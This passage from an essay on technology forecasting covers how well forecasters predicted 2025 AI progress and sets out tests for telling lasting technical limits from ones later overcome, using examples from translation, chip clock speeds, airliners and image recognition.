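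AI forecasters have done well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7. The largest error was a forecast 20 points too low, on a test of hacking skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Forecasts of training budgets also failed because of revenue, and people who predict ceilings in AI should probably worry about revenue most.

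*Technology Forecasting*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that pessimists go wrong by imagining one route to a technology, noticing that a step on it is unlikely to work, and concluding that the technology will fail. A plan that needs five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, works only 33 percent of the time. But if there are five separate routes, each with a 20 percent chance, at least one works 67 percent of the time.

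Having several possible routes past a limit improves the odds only if the routes are separate. Bar-Hillel considered giving translation machines an encyclopedia but underrated learning from text, a separate route that worked. By contrast, every way of making an airliner much faster has the same problem of high fuel costs, so five designs give hardly more chance of success than one.

### Questions that separated the two kinds

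One way to test a limit is to ask whether the argument for it would still hold for a method nobody has thought of. This test would have sorted the mathematical limits correctly. The parity theorem covers one kind of network, and the old barrier at 2.308 covered one way of multiplying matrices, while the proof of 9/4 covers every sequence of exact arithmetic operations. But the test would have given the wrong answer for aircraft, because fast airliners have stayed expensive even though nobody has proved that they must be.

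It also helps to check, as with optical lithography, whether each number in the argument comes from physics. The 60 millivolts that stopped clock speeds from rising does come from physics. But a hard limit on one quantity may not limit the thing people care about. Someone who correctly identified the 60-millivolt limit in 2004 and concluded that computers would soon stop getting more powerful would have been badly wrong, because chip makers put more processors on each chip.

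A limit is more likely to be removed if someone would gain enough to pay for removing it. By this test, Concorde's small market and the cost of reactors both suggest ceilings that last, and the money that chatbots earned explains why training budgets kept growing. But the test gives the wrong answer for translation in 1966. ALPAC found only a small market, but the language models that later translated so well came mostly from people who were not working on translation.

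For image recognition, the most useful question was which input nobody had varied. Researchers had tried many features and classifiers with roughly the same amount of compute, so the plateau was evidence about those features, not about machines in general. In 1969, the same question would have led people to try bigger perceptrons and faster computers, but they lacked a way to train the middle layer. The question would have missed this because nobody can scale up or plot an idea that no one has had yet.
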